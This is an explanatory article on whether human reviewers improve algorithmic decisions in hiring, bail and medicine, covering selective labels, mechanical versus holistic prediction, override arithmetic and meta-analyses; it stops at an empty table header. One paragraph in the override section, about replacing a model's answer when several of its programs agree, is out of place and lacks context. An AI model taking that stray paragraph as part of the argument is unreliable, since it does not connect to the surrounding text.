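# Human review of algorithmic decisions: its effect on accuracy and why people want it

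## What a human reviewer does and how accuracy is measured

In human review of an algorithmic decision, a formula or computer program assesses a case and a person can change the result before it takes effect. Employers, courts, benefits offices and hospitals use it, and the law often requires it. For example, a job applicant uploads a CV and takes an online test. The employer's software scores the answers 62 out of 100 and recommends rejection because the employer has set the pass mark at 70. A recruiter then looks at the score, reads the CV, perhaps phones the applicant, and either accepts the recommendation or invites the applicant to an interview.

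The software here is an *algorithm*, meaning any fixed procedure, from a points formula to a machine-learning model, that turns data about a case into a score, recommendation or decision. The recruiter is the *reviewer*, and an arrangement that gives her this power has a *human in the loop*. If she invites an applicant the software would have rejected, that is an *override*. She may have a good reason, such as learning by telephone that a gap in the CV was a year spent nursing a sick parent. Facts like this, which the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks, are her *private information*. Institutions keep a person in the loop largely in the hope that she will use such facts and catch the software's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail judges, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) warn that discretion can also bring back the biases and errors that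 led institutions to adopt algorithms.

### Three systems and two yardsticks

Whether the recruiter helps depends on the comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three systems: a person alone, an algorithm alone, and a person with an algorithm. In the hiring case, the recruiter reads files without a score, the software's recommendation takes effect without review, or the recruiter decides with the score in front of her.

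In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a job, and the right decision for each is known. The recruiter alone gets 650 decisions right, the software alone 750, and the recruiter with the software 700. It would be correct to report either that the software improved the recruiter's result by 50 decisions or that the recruiter worsened the software's result by 50, depending on which one working alone is used for comparison.

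People often confuse these two comparisons, and a claim that human and machine "work better together" means little unless it is clear which one was made. An employer who has only recruiters and is deciding whether to buy the software needs the first, which compares people using an algorithm with people working without it. An employer who already has the software and is deciding whether to let recruiters change its output needs the second, which compares people using the algorithm with the algorithm alone. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, uses the first as its standard of accuracy. In its experiments, members of the public recruited online predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants and borrowers, and they predicted better with the algorithm than without it under almost every way of presenting its output. But Green and Chen also noted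 that in earlier studies people who saw an algorithm's advice still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues use the second comparison because they ask whether a judge adds anything to an existing recommendation.

### Right and wrong decisions

A selection decision can go right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Would do the job well | Would do the job badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | Correct acceptance | Wrongful acceptance (false positive) |
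| Rejected | Wrongful rejection (false negative) | Correct rejection |

*Accuracy*, in its simplest sense, is the share of all decisions that fall in the two correct cells. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants would do the job well. A recruiter hires 30 people, of whom 18 turn out well. She has made 12 wrongful acceptances and, because she turned away the other 12 good applicants, 12 wrongful rejections. Her other 76 decisions were right, so her accuracy is 76%. An employer who rejected everybody would still score 70%, despite hiring no one. This measure also counts the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore attach a loss to each cell of the table. They fix the loss from a false negative at one and set the loss from a false positive higher or lower, depending on how serious the decision-maker or society considers it.

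What counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on the subject. In research on bail, the "positive" case is usually a defendant who would miss a court date or commit a crime, so a false positive is a person on whom the judge imposed bail needlessly. That person is more like a wrongly rejected job applicant than a wrongly hired one.

Error counts also depend on how lenient the reviewer is. A recruiter who starts accepting more people will wrongly reject fewer and wrongly accept more, without getting any better at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The equivalent in hiring is to have the recruiter and the software fill the same number of places.

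### The outcomes nobody sees

These calculations require knowing how every applicant would have performed, which the employer doesn't know. It learns that 18 of its 30 recruits did well and 12 did badly, but it learns nothing about the 70 applicants it rejected, so it can't tell which 12 of them it was wrong to turn away.

This is called the *selective labels problem*. Outcomes exist only for the people who were selected, so errors about the rest can't be seen. The problem also makes it hard to compare decision-makers. Suppose the employer wants to know whether the software would have chosen better than the recruiter. The software would also have taken 30 people. The recruiter hired 20 of them, and 14 of those did well. The other 10 never worked for the firm. If all 10 would have failed, the software's total is 14 good hires out of 30, compared with the recruiter's 18. If all 10 would have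 succeeded, it is 24. The software could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than the recruiter, and the records can't show which.

We cannot safely fill the gap by assuming that rejected applicants would have performed like recruits with similar scores, because the recruiter did not reject people at random. If she noticed something at interview that is not in the file, a rejected applicant with a score of 75 may be a poorer prospect than a recruit with the same score. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on how to evaluate algorithms against human decisions, describes the same problem in court, where we can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge let the defendant go. A related paper, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), adds that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even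 when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. They might fail, for example, if recruiters have never hired anyone without a degree, because reweighting the records of existing recruits cannot show how such a person would perform.

The loss of data can be large. Green and Chen began with court records of 151,461 people facing felony charges and trained their algorithm on 47,141. They dropped some for reasons such as incomplete entries, and they also had to drop everyone the courts had kept in jail, because a person in jail can't miss a hearing. Researchers on bail have partly worked around the problem by exploiting differences between judges or by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees a score. Employers can seldom do either. They can notice a bad hire from the person's work, but they get no such evidence about good applicants they rejected.

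### Decisions without an agreed answer

Selective labels hide a correct answer that exists, but some decisions may have no correct answer at all. Bail is among the decisions that most clearly have one. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law requires judges to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new offences, and forbids them to pursue other aims, so it is clear what counts as a mistaken prediction.

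College admission is at the other end. A university may want students who will get high marks, finish their degrees or go on to do research, or who come from towns that have never sent anyone, and it may want a class that mixes all of these. No later event shows that it should have admitted one applicant over another unless somebody first decides which aims count. An admissions officer who passes over the applicant with the higher predicted grades may have misjudged the applicant's ability, or may have judged it correctly and cared about something else. Only the misjudgment is an error of prediction. Hiring lies between the two. Most employers want people who do the job well, but they usually measure this by a supervisor's rating, which is itself a human judgment.

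Green and Chen cite the principle of procedural justice, which requires decisions to be fair, consistent and open to correction as well as accurate. A reviewer could therefore be worth having if she made decisions fairer, more consistent or easier to correct, even if she also made them less accurate. Her effect on accuracy is still worth measuring, and that first requires knowing how well people predict.

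### How well people do alone

Psychologists have studied that question for almost a century, long before most employers had software. They compare two ways of reaching a prediction from the same kind of file. In *holistic judgment* a person weighs the facts in her head. In *mechanical combination* a fixed rule does it, in the same way every time. (Much of the literature calls the first "clinical" and the second "statistical" or "actuarial".)

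*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the earliest comparison of the two methods to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. For each of 3,000 parolees, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the count gave a forecast for every case.

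A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin more closely resembles the work of a modern admissions office. College counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, and an eight-page personal form. A formula made the same predictions from only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors were about as accurate as the formula for women and significantly less accurate for men, so the interviews and additional material did not measurably improve on the formula's predictions.

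Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies of this kind, about 20 comparisons, in a 1954 book. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, he moved the question to the centre of applied psychology. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the rule equalled or beat the clinicians in every comparison. By their account, Meehl had at first counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

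*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) was a larger test that pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Combining information by a mechanical rule was about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Grove and Meehl's earlier account of the same project, which covered 136 studies, the gap between 50% and 60% correct was about the smallest that counted as a real difference. People had an advantage in information, since in most studies they had every fact the rule had and more, and in none did they have fewer. Experience and professional training made little or no difference. The finding is still more modest than its reputation, because people and rules were about equally accurate in a large part of the literature, where the case for the rule rests on its being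 cheaper.

The main source on selecting people for jobs and university places is a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. It covers 17 studies, with 25 samples, in which a rule and a person each combined data on the same candidates or students. It measures accuracy with the *validity coefficient*, the correlation between the rule's or person's predictions and the later outcomes. The coefficient is 0 when the predictions have no relation to the outcomes and 1 when they track them perfectly.

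| Outcome | Rule | Holistic judgment | Rule, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 | .31 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 | .46 |

A formula predicts better for the group used to set its weights than for a new group. The last column corrects for this with the strictest estimate, which is how well the same weights would work for new applicants.

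If ratings and performance are both normally distributed, ratings with a validity of .28 correctly identify the better worker from two random applicants about 59% of the time. With a validity of .44, they do so about 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neither figure is impressive, but an employer makes this choice many times. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when a firm hires three in ten applicants, holistic judgment loses a quarter of the additional good hires that a selection procedure brings.

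The results in the other rows are less certain. The training figures come from two samples totaling 188 people, and the advantage in predicting advancement disappears under the strictest estimate. For academic outcomes other than grades, such as faculty evaluations and degree completion, the two methods barely differed, though the figure for holistic judgment comes from only 161 students. Whether a formula beats an admissions committee may depend on which outcome the university cares about, and universities have not settled that question.

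### Why a consistent rule tends to win

The experts in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations. Kuncel and colleagues explain their poor showing with the lens model, a scheme from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. Imagine a recruiter who rates several hundred applicants on the basis of a test, an interview and a work sample. From her ratings a statistician can work out how much weight she gives each item on average. That yields a formula that imitates her, a "model of the judge". The statistician can also work out, from later performance, the weights that would have predicted best. The recruiter's validity then breaks down as follows:

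validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is the validity of the best formula. G is the agreement between that formula's predictions and those of the model of the judge, and it falls below 1 if her average weights are wrong. Rs is the agreement between her actual ratings and the model of her, and it falls below 1 if her weights vary from one applicant to the next. C measures insight, meaning how closely her departures from that model match what the best formula misses.

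Research that Kuncel and colleagues review puts C at or very near zero. If the recruiter's departures were shrewd, C would be large and inconsistency would do no harm. With C near zero, the second half of the expression drops out, leaving the best formula's validity multiplied by two fractions. Suppose, for illustration, that both fractions are .8. If the formula has a validity of .44, the recruiter's is .44 × .8 × .8, or .28, which is the same gap as in the table. The model of the recruiter, which has the same imperfect weights but applies them consistently, has a validity of .44 × .8, or .35.

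In practice, too, models of judges consistently outperform the judges they are based on, a result for which Kuncel and colleagues cite work by Lewis Goldberg from 1970. The recruiter who decides to count one applicant's interview double will occasionally be right. More often she is responding to something vivid, such as an easy manner, that has little to do with the work. She might also have read the same file differently on another afternoon. Researchers call this variation noise, and a fixed rule has none because it always gives the same file the same score.

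A rule can be simple and still predict better than people do. In five of the nine job-performance samples in the meta-analysis, the rule was an unweighted total or average of the candidate's marks, not fitted to any data, and it predicted better than the assessors in all five. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with well-chosen weights do even better.

One objection is that jobs change, and that a person can adapt where an equation cannot. Kuncel and colleagues say they know of no evidence that this happens. They add that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when the ideal weights shift, as long as none of them turns from positive to negative. An expert who sees that the job has changed can also alter the weights and let the equation apply them. This answers the objection well for changes that affect every applicant, but less well for a fact that matters to only one.

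### What the comparisons leave out

The comparison was between ways of combining facts, and people supplied many of those facts, including the interview ratings and assessors' marks used in the more accurate formulas. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. It was much more accurate than the psychiatric staff, and its 30 items included impressions of character that only a psychiatrist could have formed. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts' time is better spent gathering information than combining it.

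A rule that outperforms people is still often wrong. A validity of .44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in job performance (.44 squared is .19), which leaves many errors for a reviewer to find if she has a way to identify them. The true validity is probably somewhat higher for both rules and people, because most studies could measure performance only among people who were hired and because supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Kuncel and colleagues also call their set of studies modest and acknowledge that unpublished results could have shifted the averages, though they would expect those results to favour the rule.

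The general result may not hold for a particular algorithm, either. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score, calculated from age and criminal history, at randomly selected first hearings. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. But the judge did improve accuracy by the second yardstick, since the score's recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions if they had taken effect without review. This is chiefly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

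The most important limitation for human review is that nearly all of this literature compares a person alone with a rule alone, whereas a recruiter with a score on her screen uses both. Practitioners have long protested that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl dismissed this as a "plausible-sounding, middle-of-the-road 'compromise'", arguing that once the facts are in, somebody or something has to combine them, either in the head or by a rule. By this reasoning, a recruiter who weighs the software's score of 62 against her impression from a phone call is making a holistic judgment, with the score as one more item to weigh inconsistently. However, she starts from a better item than any the counsellors of 1943 had, and may need to depart from it only rarely. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which 2% of people who assessed individual candidates relied on purely mechanical methods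 and close to half combined statistical and holistic ones. They wrote that it was unknown how well the combinations worked.

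## When an override raises accuracy

Whether a recruiter improves on her software depends on how often the software is right and how well she chooses which recommendations to reverse. Let *a* be the share of the software's recommendations that are right, *h* the share of its wrong recommendations that she reverses, and *f* the share of its right ones that she reverses. An ideal reviewer would have an *h* of 100% and an *f* of zero.

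In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong recommendation always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. The software is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, so the recruiter corrects (1 − a)h of all cases and spoils af of them:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)h − af

This is positive only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. Software that is 80% accurate makes four correct recommendations for each wrong one, so to raise accuracy the recruiter must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At 90% accuracy she must be more than nine times as likely, and at 95% more than 19 times.

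### One reviewer, three algorithms

Suppose the recruiter reverses 40% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones, and that she reviews 1,000 applications.

| Software's accuracy | Wrong outputs she corrects | Right outputs she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 105 of 700 | 71.5% |
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 76% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 80.5% |

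She is equally skilled in all three rows. Better software gives her fewer wrong recommendations to fix and more right ones to spoil, and her review neither raises nor lowers accuracy when the software is right about 73% of the time. If the employer replaces the 80% software with the 90% software and keeps the same review, final accuracy rises by only 4.5 points, so the review cancels more than half of the 10-point improvement.

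If a recruiter overrides at random, her h and f are equal, so her ratio is 1 and she raises accuracy only if the software is wrong more often than right. If the software is 80% accurate and she reverses 100 of its 1,000 recommendations at random, she will on average correct 20 and spoil 80, and accuracy will fall to 74%. Angelova and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the bail judges they studied did no better than random with their overrides.

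Equivalently, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the table, 53% are right with the weakest software, 40% with the middle one and 23% with the strongest. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this requirement "Human Correction" and proves that the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the requirement is met, assuming that the algorithm is more accurate than the person and that the person changes nothing when the two agree.

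An employer could apply this test by checking how overrides turned out, but because of the selective labels problem, it could do so only for people the recruiter hired against the software's advice.

A model's most frequent answer was replaced only when at least five of eight programs written by the model agreed on a different one. Per 100 questions, this rule corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 right ones. When the rule required six programs to agree, it corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. Accuracy rose by a similar amount under both rules.

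### The same pattern among doctors

An experiment with doctors produced much the same pattern as the table. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The researchers set the share of correct recommendations at 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the recommendations, but they did better than the recommendations in the other three.

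Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants' h in that block equals their accuracy, 58%. If they had the same h in the first block, their f was about 16%. The ratio of h to f was then below 4, but they needed 9. This is a rough estimate, since the last block also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, which may have made some participants wary.

Even when people's overrides make decisions more accurate than a poor algorithm's own, the algorithm may not be worth using. Half the participants classified each recording on their own before they saw the recommendation, and in the last three blocks accuracy was lower with the recommendations than in these unaided classifications. A person who is more accurate than the algorithm gains accuracy from its recommendations only if changing her first judgment to match them corrects her more often than it misleads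 her.

Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's output and then made a final decision. In three sets, the final decisions were more accurate than both the first diagnoses and the algorithm's output. In the other four, the algorithm was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides failed the Human Correction test. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong algorithm can make people less willing or able to correct it, which they call a "dominance trap". That may happen, but the failures don't establish it, because a reviewer whose h and f never change will also fail the test once the algorithm is accurate enough, as the recruiter does in the table.

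### When one error costs more than the other

The calculations so far treat a wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance as equally bad. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give them separate costs. Rejecting a good applicant costs the firm what that person would have produced, minus the cost of hiring them. Hiring a bad one costs the firm the hiring cost, minus what that person produces. The ratio of the first cost to the second is *k*. If a good recruit would bring in $60,000 more than they cost, and a bad one costs $20,000 more than they bring in, *k* is 3, so a wrongful rejection is three times as bad as a wrongful acceptance.

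Whether an override is worth the risk now depends on its direction. When the recruiter reverses a rejection, she saves k if the applicant is good and loses 1 if the applicant is bad. If *m* is the share of the software's rejections that are wrong, reviewing rejections helps when

h/f > (1 − m)/(k·m)

When she reverses an acceptance, she saves 1 if the applicant is bad and loses k if the applicant is good. If *n* is the share of acceptances that are wrong, reviewing acceptances helps when

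h/f > k(1 − n)/n

Making wrongful rejections more costly therefore strengthens the case for reviewing rejections and weakens the case for reviewing acceptances.

Suppose the software that is 80% accurate rejects 700 applicants and accepts 300, with 100 mistakes in each group. The recruiter again reverses 40% of wrong outputs and 15% of right ones. The last two columns show the net gain, with one wrongful acceptance counted as one unit.

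| What she reviews | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain if k = 1 | Net gain if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 40 | 90 | −50 | +30 |
| Acceptances only | 40 | 30 | +10 | −50 |
| Everything | 80 | 120 | −40 | −20 |

If wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections cost the same, the firm should have her review only the acceptances, which are less reliable than the rejections. If wrongful rejections cost three times as much, it should have her review only the rejections, as an institution does when it lets people appeal against a refusal. Accuracy would then fall from 80% to 75%, but at $20,000 a unit the firm would be $600,000 better off. Having her review everything would leave the firm worse off under either set of costs.

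The gain from reviewing rejections depends on the firm being able to hire 430 people instead of 300. If it has only 300 places, every applicant the reviewer lets in displaces another. Replacing a bad applicant with a good one removes one wrongful acceptance and one wrongful rejection, and the reverse swap adds one of each. The cost ratio still affects the size of the gain or loss, but no longer affects whether review helps.

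### Predictions on a scale

Many algorithms produce a number, such as a predicted performance rating, which a reviewer can adjust by a little or a lot. This makes it easier for a person who is less accurate than the algorithm to improve the prediction, because the person's errors and the algorithm's partly cancel out. If the software predicts a rating of 6, the recruiter predicts 8 and the truth is 6.5, moving the software's prediction a quarter of the way towards the recruiter's gives the right answer.

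To find how far to move in general, suppose that neither the software nor the recruiter tends to predict too high or too low. Their errors have standard deviations *sA* for the algorithm and *sH* for the human, which measure the typical size of a miss. The correlation between the errors is *r*, which is high if the two tend to miss in the same direction on the same applicants. If the final prediction is an average with weight *w* on the recruiter and 1 − w on the software, its mean squared error is

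(1 − w)²·sA² + w²·sH² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sA·sH

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (sA² − r·sA·sH)/(sA² + sH² − 2r·sA·sH)

Suppose sA is 1, sH is 1.5 and r is 0.2. The software alone has a mean squared error of 1, and the recruiter alone has a mean squared error of 2.25. The best weight on the recruiter's judgment is about 0.26, which reduces the error to about 0.82. Equal weights give an error of 0.96, slightly better than the software alone. Any weight on her judgment above about 0.53 produces a larger error than ignoring her, and at 0.7 the error is about 1.32.

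The recruiter in this example knows something useful, but it should seldom change a hiring decision. If she also scores applicants out of 100 and her score should have a weight of 0.26, she would have to give the applicant who scored 62 more than 92 to bring the weighted average up to the pass mark of 70. An applicant who scored 69 would need only about 73 from her. A yes-or-no override gives her view full weight in both cases.

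If r is at least sA/sH, which is about 0.67 in the example, giving the recruiter's judgment any positive weight does not improve accuracy. Her errors then largely repeat the software's and add others of her own, so averaging cancels too little error to help. This could happen if she reads the same CV as the software and the same things in it mislead them both.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that, in its model, a person with an AI system can outperform either alone only if the overlap in their information is below a certain threshold. When the overlap is moderate, the system must also be neither too weak nor too strong, and the range that works shrinks as the overlap grows. With a weak system, the harm from people misusing its advice outweighs the benefit, and a very strong system does better without them.

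### Knowing which outputs are wrong

A person and an algorithm that make different mistakes could correct each other, but only if someone can tell whose answer to take. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people answered 62.5% of a set of AI safety questions correctly, and the AI model Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. On 12.7% of all the questions, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78%. Actual methods of choosing between the collected answers were little more accurate overall than the better single source.

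A person's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether to take their answer or the software's, even when that confidence is well founded. Suppose a recruiter gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of doing well, and 80 of them do. The software recommends hiring 75 of the 100, of whom 72 do well, and rejecting the other 25, of whom only 8 do well. The recruiter's confidence was justified for the group as a whole, but if she overrode the software on the 25 it rejected, she would be right less than a third of the time.

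Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general version of this. They assume that each party's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, as the recruiter's did. Any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will then do worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party. This includes averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident. Such rules may still work well in a particular office, but to know that, the office would need records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes for the same cases. A rule that always follows one party can safely make an exception only when the other is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

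In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the reviewer's task with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the algorithm. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. The share of errors she catches is h, and her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she reports as errors, is f.

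Both quantities can be calculated from h and f. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

sensitivity: d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

criterion: c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer with a higher criterion wants stronger evidence before she overrides. The recruiter with an h of 40% and an f of 15% has a sensitivity of about 0.78 and a criterion of about 0.64.

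She could keep the same sensitivity but become more cautious. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width, her best policy with the 80% software would then be to reverse about 8% of wrong outputs and 1.5% of right ones. In 1,000 applications she would correct 17 and spoil 12, so accuracy would rise to about 80.5% instead of falling to 76%. With the 90% software, her best policy would be to override only one or two applications in 1,000, and the gain would be negligible.

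A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 could improve the 90% software's accuracy much more. At her best criterion, she would correct 46 of its 100 errors and spoil 16 of its 900 right outputs, raising accuracy to 93%. She would catch only a few more errors than the first recruiter in the opening table, who spoiled 135 right outputs. Telling reviewers to override less can therefore prevent most of the harm, but a substantial gain in accuracy requires reviewers who are better at recognising errors.

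The way software presents its output can also change a person's criterion without changing her accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and they accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI help. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity or overall accuracy between the two groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The experiment measured how well people detected themes, not the AI's mistakes, so it cannot provide values for h and f.

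Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. Here a reviewer first needs a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which of her overrides were hits and which were false alarms.

A reviewer can recognise errors in two main ways. She may see that the software has mishandled the facts it was given, for example by misreading the dates on a CV and recording a ten-year career as one year. Or she may have information the software lacks. Researchers call the clearest instances of this "broken leg" cases, after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg. If the recruiter learns such a decisive fact about 20 of 1,000 applicants, all 20 of whom the software has misjudged, and corrects only those recommendations, she raises accuracy by two percentage points. If she also reverses 20 correct recommendations on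 a hunch, she loses the whole gain.

Private information can also lose its value as algorithms improve. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier work in which people had checked AI models' answers with encouraging results. They found that the checkers had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable. As an algorithm becomes more accurate, a reviewer's h may therefore fall while the ratio of h to f that she needs rises.

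## How people combine an algorithm's output with their own judgment

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on how people use an algorithm's output. The experiments came from 74 papers, which they chose from 5,126 and which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Their main requirement was that a paper give separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, because both yardsticks require all three. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as the recruiter does.

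The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into 370 effects on a common scale, *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average), with a correction for small samples. If the number of correct decisions recruiters made out of 100 had a standard deviation of 8, an effect of 0.5 would mean four more correct decisions on average.

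| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
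| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI help made people better than they were alone, by about five decisions in 100 for the recruiters in the example. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about two decisions in 100. For an employer whose software already beats its recruiters, the third row is the relevant one, because it always compares the combination with the AI alone. In that comparison, the combination does worse by about four decisions in 100.

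The figure of −0.23 is fairly robust. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single effect, experiment or paper they left out, and they found no sign that unpublished results had distorted it. They did find a sign of such distortion in the 0.64 gain over people alone. Less precise experiments tended to report larger gains, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published, so the true gain is probably smaller.

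### Why it matters who is better alone

One of the pooled papers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

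The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain the result. It misidentified the bird in 27 of every 100 pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes. For every 100 hotel reviews, they overturned four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both tasks, but the AI's mistakes about birds may simply have been easier to see.

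A better algorithm can make the final decisions more accurate even if the reviewer takes more away from the algorithm's own accuracy, as happened to the recruiter with the 90% software. The −0.54 measures how far people using the AI fell short of the AI alone. Where the AI outperformed people, they gained 0.74 over working alone, compared with an overall average of 0.64. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of loose talk about humans in the loop, infers from this pattern that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the −0.54 doesn't mean that people's decisions got worse as the AI got better.

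The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining human and AI judgment reduced accuracy in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options. It slightly improved results in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, although the confidence interval includes zero because only 34 effects came from such tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks are easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and a person then had to choose between the two answers. Hiring, bail and benefits decisions work the same way.

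On average, people did not do significantly better or worse when the AI explained its answer or reported how confident it was, though both are popular ways of helping people choose.

### What the average hides

Results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in effects on the stricter comparison came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The kind of task and the relative skill of people and AI explain some of these differences, but much remains unexplained. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular office, which may do much better or worse.

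The researchers also did not pick their tasks to represent real workplaces. Some tested doctors, but others tested students or people paid to do small online jobs, and many built their own screens and materials. Most also counted all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in medical or bail decisions, a person may be worth including if she prevents a few very serious errors, even if she lowers average performance.

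The collection also ends in mid-2023 and contains little evidence on language models. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most studies of people using generative AI looked at attitudes or user experience. Those that measured performance tended to leave out how well the AI did alone, so they can't show whether adding a person improved the results.

### Predicting with a risk score

Two sets of experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, both from before the period that the meta-analysis covers, show in more detail how people use a score. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people online and gave each of them short profiles of 25 real defendants. The participants estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The profiles listed the five facts that the algorithm used, plus the defendant's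 race and gender. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the algorithm's prediction.

Every prediction earned a score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not. Participants received a bonus proportional to their scores, so they could expect to earn the most by reporting their true estimates.

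Green and Chen then ran the larger experiments mentioned earlier, in which 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. Some saw only the profile, and some also saw the algorithm's prediction. Others made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs.

| Average score | Bail, first experiment | Bail, larger experiment | Loans |
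|---|---|---|---|
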